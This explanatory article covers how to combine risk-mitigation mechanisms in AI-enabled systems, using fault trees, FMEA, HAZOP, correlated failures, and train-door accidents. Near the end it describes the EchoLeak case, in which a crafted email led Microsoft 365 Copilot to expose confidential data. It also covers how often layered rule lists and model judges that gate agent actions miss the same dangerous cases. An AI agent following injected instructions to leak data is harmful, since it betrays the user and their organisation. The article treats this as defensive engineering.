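# Combining risk mitigation mechanisms in AI-enabled systems and handling unforeseen hazards

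## What are mitigation mechanisms, and why is one not enough?

A mitigation mechanism, or mechanism for short, is any part of a system or procedure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Examples include a seat belt and a rule that a second pharmacist checks a prescription. Systems that contain an AI model usually have several mechanisms, such as filters on the model's output, people who review its decisions, backup components, and a slower mode for when something breaks. Safety engineers have long chosen and combined mechanisms for aircraft, reactors and railways. This practice is newer in machine learning, where models now help drive cars and read medical scans. They also run as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as issuing refunds or editing databases.

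Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies publish for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor injury can rank alike. Safety means freedom from risk that society does not tolerate, so a safe system may still carry some risk. How much is tolerable depends on the setting. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft whose tolerable risk differs between commercial and military use.

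A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. This definition is more useful to a designer than the guide's "potential source of harm", which covers almost anything. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on building software around machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The hazard is necessary for an accident but not sufficient, since nobody gets hurt if the pavement is empty. A mechanism can therefore keep the robot out of that condition or limit the damage once the robot is in it.

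### The model as an unreliable component

Making such a robot safer takes more than a better model. The same chapter explains why with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve does more for safety, even on a tank with thinner walls. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls. Engineers therefore treat the model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system on the assumption that any single prediction may be wrong.

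"Unreliable" here means that a model's mistakes cluster on certain inputs. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the textbook, contrasts this with steel train axles, which break more or less independently of each other, so an engineer can calculate the odds of two breaking together. An obstacle detector could be right 99.99% of the time and still miss every wheelchair user, because wheelchair users are such a small share of the cases being averaged. Real detectors have milder versions of this fault. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection for driverless cars, cites earlier findings that detectors miss children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin.

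A benchmark from Google allows a rough check on how strong the clustering is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 questions that people find easy to 18 models, in groups of four closely related variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. If errors at those rates fell at random, a model would get all four variants right four times each, sixteen correct answers in a row, for only 52% to 72% of the groups. The measured average was 85.8%. So the errors sat in a minority of groups, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, the ability that a camera-based safety system depends on. (The questions had each tripped up some earlier model, so the error rates themselves say little about ordinary use.)

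Mistakes also tend to repeat. Most trained models give the same output for the same input, so a detector that missed a passenger yesterday will probably miss the same passenger today. Agents built on language models are less consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. Agents that solved a task in one run still often failed it in another. Reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new models, despite large gains in accuracy. Intermittent mistakes are harder to find in testing than repeated ones, because an agent that fails one run in five can pass a test and still fail when a customer uses it.

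Developers also cannot list a model's mistakes in advance. Models learn correlations, including accidental ones. For example, *Planning for Mistakes* mentions image classifiers that mistake dogs for wolves when there is snow in the background. The designer does not know which accidental correlations the model has learned, and intuition is a poor guide. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled broken tools well but had trouble with reworded instructions. Strength at one kind of task also predicts little about performance at another. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which sets simple visual tasks such as counting shapes, people scored 96.1% and the best model scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Researchers can search for weak spots systematically, as *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable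 Dimensions* (2025) does for pedestrian detectors, but the search covers only dimensions that someone has chosen beforehand.

The National Academies call it essentially impossible to close the gap through training alone, so the rest of the safety has to come from outside the model. An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the most critical subsystems have to achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The first figure counts errors per image and the second normally counts failures per hour of operation, but changing the unit would do little to reduce a difference of more than seven orders of magnitude. The best models of late 2026 still got 2% to 4% of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions wrong.

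### Mechanisms on the doors of a driverless train

*Planning for Mistakes* works through the alternatives using the example of a driverless train, similar to those on London's Docklands Light Railway, which has run without drivers since 1987. A camera covers each doorway, and a model checks the image for anyone standing there. If it detects no one, the doors close. A pressure sensor in the door stops them if they close on something.

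The camera model can miss a passenger and let the doors close on them, or it can raise a false alarm, mistaking a shadow for a person and keeping the train at the platform. With both the model and the sensor in place, a passenger gets trapped only if the model misses them and the sensor fails, or if an operator has overridden both.

Human review lets a person notice and correct the model's mistakes. A remote operator might check the camera image before every departure, or only when a doorway stays blocked. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants to this kind of review, since the assistants' errors matter less when a programmer approves the code before it takes effect. But review depends on attention, and people who get too many prompts start to dismiss them unread.

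Some actions can be undone. If train doors close on a bag, they can reopen, leaving the passenger startled and the train delayed by a few seconds. Similarly, version history can restore a document, and an appeal can restore a blocked account. This protection is inexpensive where it applies, but it cannot help a passenger whom a moving train has already injured.

A guardrail is a check outside the model that limits what the model's output can cause. One example is a train's door interlock, a circuit that withholds traction power while any door is open, regardless of the camera model's output. *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, a practice guide for engineers, distinguishes checks on the input before it reaches the model, checks on the output before anyone acts on it, and limits on operation, such as a maximum waiting time for each call to the model. Guardrails can also fail.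 In April 2022, a Boston subway train left a station with a passenger caught in a door, and he died. The interlock should have kept the train from moving, but federal investigators found that a short circuit had defeated it, according to the news report *Short circuit cited in ’22 Red Line fatality when door trapped rider*.

The pressure sensor is a checker, a component that monitors the part of the system that acts and intervenes when something looks wrong. The textbook also classifies it as a guardrail, since the categories overlap. The sensor measures force on the door without assessing the camera image or the model's output. Most checkers have to work indirectly, because a component that could directly determine whether the model was correct would make the model unnecessary. Similarly, a gyroscope can detect a train leaning too far in a curve and trigger the brakes. A checker misses any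 problem that doesn't affect the signal it monitors.

Fallback means switching to simpler or more limited behaviour after detecting a problem. If a door camera fails, the railway can put staff on the platform and run fewer trains. If a train loses its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it can continue on cameras at lower speed and with more space ahead. A dead camera triggers the switch, but a wrong answer given with high confidence does not, because nothing signals a problem.

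Another mechanism checks the model's input for that trigger. It flags pictures that are very dark, blurred or otherwise unlike the training data, so that the system can ignore the model's output and have a person take over at the doorway. It is hard to define what counts as unlike the training data because, as the National Academies note, any camera image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

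Redundancy means having a spare, such as a second camera at each door that takes over when the first fails. This handles random hardware faults but does little about the model's own mistakes, since two copies of one model will miss the same passenger. Engineers therefore prefer to combine different kinds of sensor. *站台门间隙异物自动检测系统设计与实现* describes a Chinese design for fully automatic metros that combines camera images with lidar to find objects caught in the gap at the platform doors.

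Containment limits what a component can reach or change, however it behaves. The door controller should share nothing with the advertising screens, so that a crash in one cannot spread to the other. A US Navy ship once lacked that separation. Someone entered data into a database application, which caused a division by zero. The error took down a central control component, and the ship needed a three-hour reboot. However, containment does not protect the door controller from the camera model's wrong predictions, because the controller is supposed to receive that model's output.

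### Gaps, interference and hazards nobody listed

Each of these mechanisms fails in some situations, so the natural remedy is to add a second mechanism that fails in different ones. Engineers call mechanisms combined this way layers, and harm gets through only if every layer misses it. But layers can still fail in the same situation, as they did in two British accidents. Neither accident involved an AI model. Instead, a person watching camera pictures did the job that the model does in the textbook's example.

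The first happened on the Docklands Light Railway itself. As the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station* (2017) recounts, a door closed on part of a passenger's coat that was too small for the obstacle sensor to detect. The staff member dispatching the train relied on CCTV, but defects in the system hid that door. The passenger struggled partly out of the coat before the train dragged it away.

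The Branch's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026) describes the second. In November 2024, the doors of an Elizabeth line train in west London closed on a passenger's hand. The European standard requires train doors to detect a bar 30 mm thick and 60 mm high, and to close on one 10 mm thick and 50 mm high. A small adult hand is about 75 mm high, but the fingers are only about 18 mm thick. The doors met the standard, and very probably failed to detect the hand because the fingers were too thin. The driver also missed the hand while checking four camera pictures of a crowded platform. The driver applied power three seconds after the interlock cleared, and the train dragged the passenger about 12 metres.

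Mitigation mechanisms can interfere with each other. One can make another less effective, or the two together can create a new hazard. A more sensitive door, for example, raises more false alarms. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Fault of Train Door Anti-extrusion Function Mistriggering and Countermeasures* that on fully automatic metro lines, the function that stops doors squeezing people triggers falsely so often that it seriously disrupts service. An operator who has to keep trains moving then has a reason to override the protection, which is one of the ways a passenger can become trapped, according to the textbook. Under the ISO/IEC guide, drafters should take care that a measure against one risk does not produce another intolerable one.

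The Elizabeth line's designers faced this trade-off. They left out an active system for detecting trapped objects, partly because they feared it would make the trains less reliable. They judged that platform cameras, together with barrier doors on the central section's platforms, would cover the risk. Ealing Broadway is outside the central section, so it had only the cameras and the driver's observation.

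The other problem is that most mechanisms address only hazards that someone has already identified. In the ISO/IEC guide, "safe" means protected from *recognized* hazards. Designers identify hazards with methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and then design mechanisms for them. *Safety* acknowledges that none of these methods can guarantee a complete list of hazards. An unforeseen hazard is one missing from the designers' analysis because nobody thought of its cause, its conditions or the harm itself.

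Everyone involved at Ealing Broadway knew that doors can trap people, but the risk assessments did not account for a change in platform conditions. The railway installed the platform cameras in 2017 and assessed their pictures in 2018. In 2020, a new waiting room was built at least 0.7 metres closer to the platform edge than the old one. The investigators could find no fresh assessment of the cameras after that, and the train operator's 2023 risk assessment did not identify the narrowed stretch as an added danger. On the night of the accident, passengers crowded there, beside the door that trapped the passenger's hand, and the investigators think the crowd may explain why the driver did not notice the hand. A bystander and a member of the platform staff pulled the passenger free.

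## How are mechanisms chosen for a particular system?

The Elizabeth line's designers judged that cameras and barrier doors would cover the risk of trapped passengers. Safety engineers have a procedure for documenting judgements like this so that others can check them. They name the harm, work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it, and place mechanisms to prevent the most likely combinations. Their main tool is the fault tree. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US nuclear regulator, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updated it for spacecraft.

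### From the harm back to its causes

A fault tree starts from a harm in the real world, such as a passenger trapped in a train door. *Planning for Mistakes* puts wrong predictions further down the tree, among the causes, because a wrong prediction hurts nobody unless the doors then close. Each tree covers one harm, so delays from false alarms and a passenger dragged along the platform by a moving train need separate trees. Even a complex system may need only a few trees. Analysts drew three for the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, and NASA reports that these gave a complete overview of the system.

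The events that lead to the harm appear below it, joined by gates. An AND gate means all the events under it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. In the textbook's tree, an AND gate joins the failures of the camera system and the pressure sensor, and an OR gate joins that pair to the operator's override. The camera system fails if the model predicts wrongly, the camera breaks or the light is poor. The sensor fails if its hardware malfunctions or the software reading it crashes.

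Engineers stop splitting events in a fault tree when more detail would not help, and they call the events at the bottom basic events. A model's mistake is normally a basic event, because nobody can reliably say why a model got a particular image wrong. Failures of the design's assumptions about its surroundings also belong in the tree. If the design relies on good lighting and careful operators, bad lighting and careless overrides are events.

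A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the harm. It is minimal if removing any one of its events would prevent the harm. The door has seven minimal cut sets, leaving aside the passenger's presence, which all of them require. Six pair one of the three camera problems with one of the two sensor problems, and the seventh is the override alone.

This list is useful even without probabilities. The override is a cut set by itself, and NASA notes that such single events are often the weak links where engineers concentrate their upgrades. A cut set of identical parts, such as two sensors of the same model, is also suspect because one manufacturing defect could disable both.

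A designer can lengthen a cut set, so that more failures must occur together to cause harm, or eliminate an event as a cause of harm. A second pressure sensor lengthens every two-event cut set that includes a faulty sensor, because both sensors must then fail. Eliminating an event is better when possible. In the textbook's example, the door can close when the software reading the sensor crashes. If the door instead stays open whenever that software stops responding, a crash can no longer trap anyone, which removes three of the seven cut sets.

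### The train door in numbers

The figures here are invented. Suppose that, with a person in the door, the camera model misses them 1 time in 1,000, the pressure sensor fails 1 time in 10,000, and an operator has overridden both 1 time in 1,000,000. If these events are independent, the probability of trapping the person is

(1/1,000 × 1/10,000) + 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 in a million + 1 in a million = 1.1 in a million.

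Adding the cut sets' probabilities counts a few cases twice, but the error is negligible at probabilities this small. If people stood in closing doors ten million times a year, they would get trapped 11 times, 10 of them because of overrides.

| Change to the design | People trapped per million in the door | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | – |
| Camera model misses 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 | 8% |
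| Third sensor, failing 1 time in 1,000 | 1.0001 | 9% |
| Half as many overrides | 0.6 | 45% |
| Override bypasses the camera but not the pressure sensor | 0.1001 | 91% |

The third sensor makes the first cut set a thousand times less likely, but the total falls by only 9% because that cut set made up 9% of it. A perfect camera model would reduce the total by no more than that. Halving the overrides, perhaps by having a second person confirm each one, cuts the total by 45%. The change in the last row reduces the total the most, since an override then traps someone only if the pressure sensor also fails. Whether a railway could accept that change depends on how often the pressure sensor holds up trains for no reason.

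NASA also recommends calculating how the risk changes if an event is certain to happen. A perfect pressure sensor would lower the risk by 9%, while a failed one would raise it about 900-fold, to roughly 1 in 1,000. So there is little reason to buy a better sensor but a very good reason to inspect the existing one. In NASA's experience with real systems, only 10% to 20% of basic events usually contribute much to the total risk, and some analyses have made it possible to cut spending on safety measures by as much as 40% without raising the probability of failure.

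The ranking depends heavily on the override figure, which describes human behaviour and is probably the hardest to estimate. Engineers deal with this by repeating the calculation with other values. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, a power industry research institute, teaches this technique as a sensitivity study. If overrides happened only 1 time in 10 million, the third sensor would cut the risk by half and halving the overrides would cut it by a quarter. The two options would be equally effective if overrides happened about 1 time in 5 million. The railway therefore only needs enough evidence to tell whether its override rate is above or below that value.

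The other weak point is the assumption that the sensor and the camera fail independently. A coat hem too thin for the sensor may also be too small for the camera, which would make the first cut set more likely than 0.1 in a million.

### Events the tree lacks

A fault tree contains only the faults its author considers realistic. Two other methods help fill it in by working forwards from a component's failure to the harm.

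Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table with a row for each way a component can fail. Each row records the failure's effects, its likely causes, how anyone would notice it, and what to do about it. The camera model gets at least two rows, one for misses and one for false alarms. Someone drawing a fault tree for trapped passengers would probably leave out false alarms, since they keep the doors open. But false alarms delay the train, and one remedy the textbook suggests is to let a remote operator override the system. In the invented figures, that override causes ten of every eleven cases of trapped passengers. Because a remedy for delays can cause injuries in this way, engineers redraw the tree after adding a mechanism.

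The same table can cover how a model is made. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) applies it to eleven steps of machine learning, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. The template comes from work on self-driving vehicles at Torc Robotics. One failure mode is a data request that takes so long that the model learns from the wrong season. The remedy is to specify the season, place and weather in the request. Another failure mode is a small timing mismatch between cameras and lidar, which engineers can correct by time-stamping the data. Neither failure would appear in a fault tree that treats the model's mistake as a basic event.

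Teams usually rank the rows by a risk priority number, which multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. On the usual scales of 1 to 10, a deadly failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team working down the list would fix the nuisance first, so it makes sense to look at severity separately.

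In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts prompt ideas by asking what the guidewords NO, MORE, LESS, PART OF, REVERSE, EARLY and LATE would mean for each component. For the door camera, LATE could mean that a detection arrives after the doors have started to close. PART OF could mean that the model detects a passenger's body but not their trailing coat, a failure much like the accident at Bank. Some combinations aren't useful, and it is hard to say what the reverse of detecting an obstacle would be. Researchers have proposed more guidewords for machine learning, including INCOMPLETE and PERTURBED, which analysts can also apply to training data and monitoring.

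In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest imagining how a poor or malicious worker would behave in a job that an AI system has taken over from people. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day of its release, users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have foreseen this. The textbook recommends fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP only because they are better than unstructured brainstorming or no analysis.

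### Remove, guard, warn

Several mechanisms can usually break the same cut set. Engineers have a standard order of preference among them: remove the hazard if possible, otherwise guard against it, and rely on warnings last. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, divides this into five steps:

1. Choose a design without the hazard.
2. Change the design so that the harm is less likely or less severe.
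3. Add engineered devices, such as the pressure sensor in the door.
4. Add devices that warn people, such as a chime.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A US Air Force instruction from May 2026 still requires this order. The EU's AI Act has a shorter version for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to help providers comply with these rules had appeared.

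The order exists mainly because people are inconsistent. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance on workplace safety, rates removal, substitution and engineered controls as more effective because they work without much human involvement. A sign protects only those who read it and act on it every time. Removal also works whatever would have triggered the hazard, whereas a guard responds only to triggers it can sense. Under MIL-STD-882E, no amount of training or warning is enough to rate a hazard "eliminated", and programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone where someone could die.

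But the order doesn't determine how much protection is enough. *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*, an article in the trade magazine *In Compliance*, objects that the order presents measures as alternatives when designers normally combine them, for example by using both a machine guard and a label telling the operator not to remove it. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) calls inherently safer design the most robust approach, but similarly finds that most facilities need other protections too, and that the alternatives can carry conflicting risks.

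The order can also rank a worse mechanism above a better one. Having a second person confirm each override is a procedure, at the bottom of the list, but in the invented figures it could work better than a third sensor, which is two steps higher. The cut sets are a better guide to which candidate to build, but the order is good for generating candidates, particularly design changes that people tend to overlook, such as an override that leaves the pressure sensor on.

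### What decides between mechanisms

The more severe the possible harm, the more evidence a mechanism needs. Mistakes that a user can easily undo, such as a wrong thermostat setting, need little protection. For modest harms, Bloomfield and Rushby think statistically valid testing might be enough, though they say ordinary AI benchmarks do not qualify. For severe harms, they want a simpler guard around the model, built by conventional engineering and thoroughly verified.

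A person can be one of the mechanisms only if there is enough time for human review. A doctor can spend several minutes on a scan, but nobody can review a camera image while doors are closing on a hand.

Analysis tools or simulators can also test some outputs, such as schedules, engineering designs and software, regardless of how the model produced them. Where such an independent check exists, it is usually the first mechanism to consider. The train door has only the pressure sensor's indirect check.

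The harm from false alarms is easy to overlook because it appears in a different fault tree. Detectors sit under an AND gate in the tree for trapped passengers, so each added detector helps, but they sit under an OR gate in the tree for delays, because any one of them can hold the train. Suppose each detector wrongly holds the doors once in 1,000 closings. Going from two detectors to three then causes about 50% more false holds and 9% fewer trappings. If the extra holds led staff to override the system 10% more often, the reduction in trappings would be lost.

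Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. An emergency brake simple enough to verify may intervene too often and too harshly. They suggest adding a second guard that uses AI to perceive the road and intervenes earlier, so that the brake is seldom needed.

The same criteria help decide how much the model should do by itself. The textbook borrows three options from the engineer Geoff Hulten: the system can act automatically, prompt a person to approve an action, or add information to what the person sees. Automation suits cases where the model is very reliable or its mistakes do little harm. Prompts suit rare decisions with serious consequences. Adding information suits models that are often wrong.

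### An email assistant, an image reader and a software agent

An email-reply assistant suggests answers that the user can send with a click. An FMEA would list suggestions that are off topic, rude, biased or slow to appear. The worst is an offensive message, which the user cannot easily take back once it is sent. The best protection, at the top of the order of preference, is that the assistant cannot send anything itself. The user has to choose a suggestion first and has plenty of time to read it.

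A list of banned words or a second model can screen out offensive suggestions. A false alarm does little harm because the user just sees one fewer suggestion, so the designer can set the filter to reject anything doubtful. A pop-up asking "are you sure?" would probably annoy people more than it helped. But if the assistant sent replies by itself, every offensive draft that got past the filter would reach someone, so the filter alone would no longer be adequate.

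When an AI system reads medical images, both kinds of error are serious, since a miss can delay a cancer patient's treatment and a false alarm can send a healthy person for a biopsy. There is usually time for review, but often no independent way to check the answer until further tests come back. That favours adding information, for example by highlighting suspicious areas, which a radiologist can compare with the scan before making the decision. Free text is riskier than highlighting. Bloomfield and Rushby cite OpenAI's transcription system Whisper, which sometimes adds phrases that nobody said and in medical records can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. Radiologists provide a more independent check if they write down their own reading before looking at the model's, though this takes longer.

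Review by a radiologist does not solve every problem. The National Academies describe a frequent one in which developers train a system on patients at a university hospital, and another hospital then uses it for a very different group, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate goes up. The second hospital can check for this by testing the system on its own past scans before using it and tracking errors afterwards. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but meeting a threshold at one hospital is little evidence that the system will meet it at another. The manual could warn that patient populations differ, but a warning is the weakest kind of mechanism, and the harm can be fatal.

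A software agent with access to company data has less familiar hazards. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A crafted email could cause the assistant to expose confidential data without the user clicking anything. A fault tree for this kind of leak would have four events under an AND gate: hostile text reaches the agent, the model follows it, the agent can read confidential data, and it has some way to send the data out. The second event is a model mistake, so the designer should assume it will happen and work on preventing the other three.

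Most of the mechanisms that suit those three events are forms of containment. Qi and colleagues list permissions limited to what the task requires, login credentials that open only certain systems, isolated environments for running code, and filters that remove sensitive data. An agent that summarises customer complaints does not need to read the payroll. If it has no access to the payroll, no email can make it leak that data, whatever the model does with the text. Containment also means that the agent can do less, a trade-off noted in the survey.

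Reversibility matters more for the agent than for the other two systems, because it varies from one action to the next. A company with backups and a good log can roll back a mistaken database edit, so the agent can make such edits without asking, but nobody can recall a leaked file. The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E puts a loss of $10 million or more in the same top severity category as a death, and a large leak could easily cost that much. It therefore makes sense to require approval before the agent sends data outside the company, deletes records permanently or makes payments. If the agent asked for approval at every step, people would dismiss the prompts unread. Independent checks help with part of the agent's work. Tests can catch faulty code before it runs, but no comparable tool can determine whether an email to a supplier reveals too much.

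This analysis works better when the agent has a specific function. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can predict such a system's hazards from its function and setting. For a general-purpose assistant, they would have to consider everything that anyone might use it for. Restricting an agent to processing invoices leaves fewer uses to consider and removes some hazards altogether. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a medical advice system, which does not need to be able to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons.

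## How much safety does each further layer add?

The calculation for the train door multiplied the camera model's miss rate by the pressure sensor's failure rate. The usual argument for adding layers relies on the same multiplication. If two layers each miss 1 dangerous case in 100, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. Ten layers that each miss 1 case in 10 would together miss 1 in ten billion.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another. If ten layers each miss 1 case in 10 and all miss the same cases, the set also misses 1 in 10, and nine of the layers add nothing. Most real sets lie between these extremes, so a designer needs to know both how often each layer misses and how much the misses overlap.

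### Correlation and common causes

For two layers that examine the same cases and have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term comes from the multiplication argument. In the second term, ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is 0 if they fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, their study of safeguards around chat models, that the formula is exact.

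Correlation does the most damage to good layers. The table applies the formula to two equally good layers with a correlation of 0.1.

| Miss rate of each layer | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if ρ = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 times |

The second layer still helps in every row. When each layer misses 1% of dangerous cases, the two together miss about a ninth as many as one layer would. But multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the pair's miss rate by a factor of eleven.

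A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a second layer is useful either, because ρ cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ. Suppose one layer misses 1% of cases and a second misses 50%, including all of that 1%. The second layer then adds nothing, yet ρ is only 0.1.

Engineers often work from causes instead of correlations. A common cause is a single condition that makes several mechanisms fail together, such as a dead power supply or a maintenance error repeated on every unit. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple formula for two layers. If a common cause defeats both with probability q, and they otherwise fail independently, the probability that both fail is

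q + (1−q)p₁p₂.

With p₁ and p₂ at 1% and q at 0.1%, the joint failure rate is 0.11%, again eleven times the rate if failures were independent. Ten of every eleven joint failures come from the common cause. An operator's override of both train door detectors is also a common cause, so reducing overrides helped much more in that case than adding a third sensor.

A value of 0.1% is realistic for q. Reliability engineers use a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher if the components share an environment, a design or maintenance. The beta factor in the example is about 9%, within that range. Even at 1%, the joint failure rate would be twice what it would be if the failures were independent.

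Using different technologies removes some common causes of failure but not all. The collider's monitors measure different things, such as magnet currents and beam losses, but Sakharov notes that they may rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. If the train's camera and pressure sensor act through one door controller, a fault in it disables both.

### Hard cases

Two layers can fail together even if they share no parts and their builders never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this can happen just because some cases are harder than others for both layers.

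Suppose that half of all cases are easy and the other half are hard. Each of two layers misses 1% of the easy cases and 19% of the hard ones, and within each half the layers fail independently. Both layers then miss 0.01% of the easy cases and 3.61% of the hard ones, or 1.81% of all cases. Each layer misses 10% of all cases, so multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 1%. The true rate is higher because 95% of the cases that get past the first layer are hard, so the second layer misses 18.1% of them instead of 10%.

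| Layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with uneven difficulty | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.34% | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.065% | 6.5 times |

The gap widens because each layer passes on a harder mix of cases than it received.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general form of this result. The joint miss rate is the product of the two layers' average miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both layers. The covariance can be negative. If one layer misses 1% of the first half of cases and 19% of the second, and the other layer does the reverse, both miss only 0.19% of all cases, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. A camera and a lidar come closer to this pattern than two cameras do, since darkness affects only the camera.

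Whether a layer is independent therefore depends on which other layer it is compared with. Ghanem gives the example of a person who reads a model's verdict before forming a view. That person is no longer an independent check on that model, but may still be a good independent check on another.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether failures are independent. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, which called for using radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program was extremely reliable, but in a million tests the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

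In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They varied the agent system, the model and the programming language, and kept the 48 versions that passed a first screen of 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of these joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification that all the versions shared.

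Combining versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three decide by majority vote, the average fell from 387 failures for a single version to 131 for a group. But the benefit was very uneven, because 68% of the groups never failed and the rest failed about 416 times each. The difference depended on whether two versions in a group had the same fault.

Testing can reveal strong overlap like this, but it cannot confirm independence between very reliable components. If two components each fail once in 10,000 cases, showing that they fail together only once in 100 million would take hundreds of millions of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate such a claim, although testing can support modest confidence. They also see no strong reason to believe it, because some situations are hard for any perception system. In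 San Francisco, for example, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a self-driving taxi that then dragged the victim along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this situation.

### A rule list and four model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much layers overlap when they decide whether an AI agent's proposed action, such as running a command, may go ahead. It tested five layers on 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which a layer should block. One layer was a list of 174 rules that search the action's text for known patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, so the results do not show how well the layers would stop a determined attacker.

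Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2% (29 of 560), compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. In the two-layer formula, that is a correlation of about 0.43. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Combining one of these judges with the rule list worked much better. The rule list alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

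Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. One layer misses 10.5%, and two independent layers with that miss rate would miss 1.1%. The two judges together had a measured miss rate of 5.2%, which is equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 independent layers. The second judge therefore added about a third of what an independent judge would have added.

Yang's stricter count credits a layer only for actions it stopped. By that count, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth 1.65. The rule list and one judge together were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. In a later test, the OpenAI judge and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek were together worth 1.26 layers.

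A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Yang took each possible set of three of the four judges and counted the extra dangerous actions that one more layer caught. Over the four sets, the original rule list added 86 catches and a fourth judge added 22. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions, added 9. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but with the expanded list, no set of three judges caught any more dangerous actions than with the original. Nearly all the new catches were on cloud-related examples, all of which the four judges had already caught.

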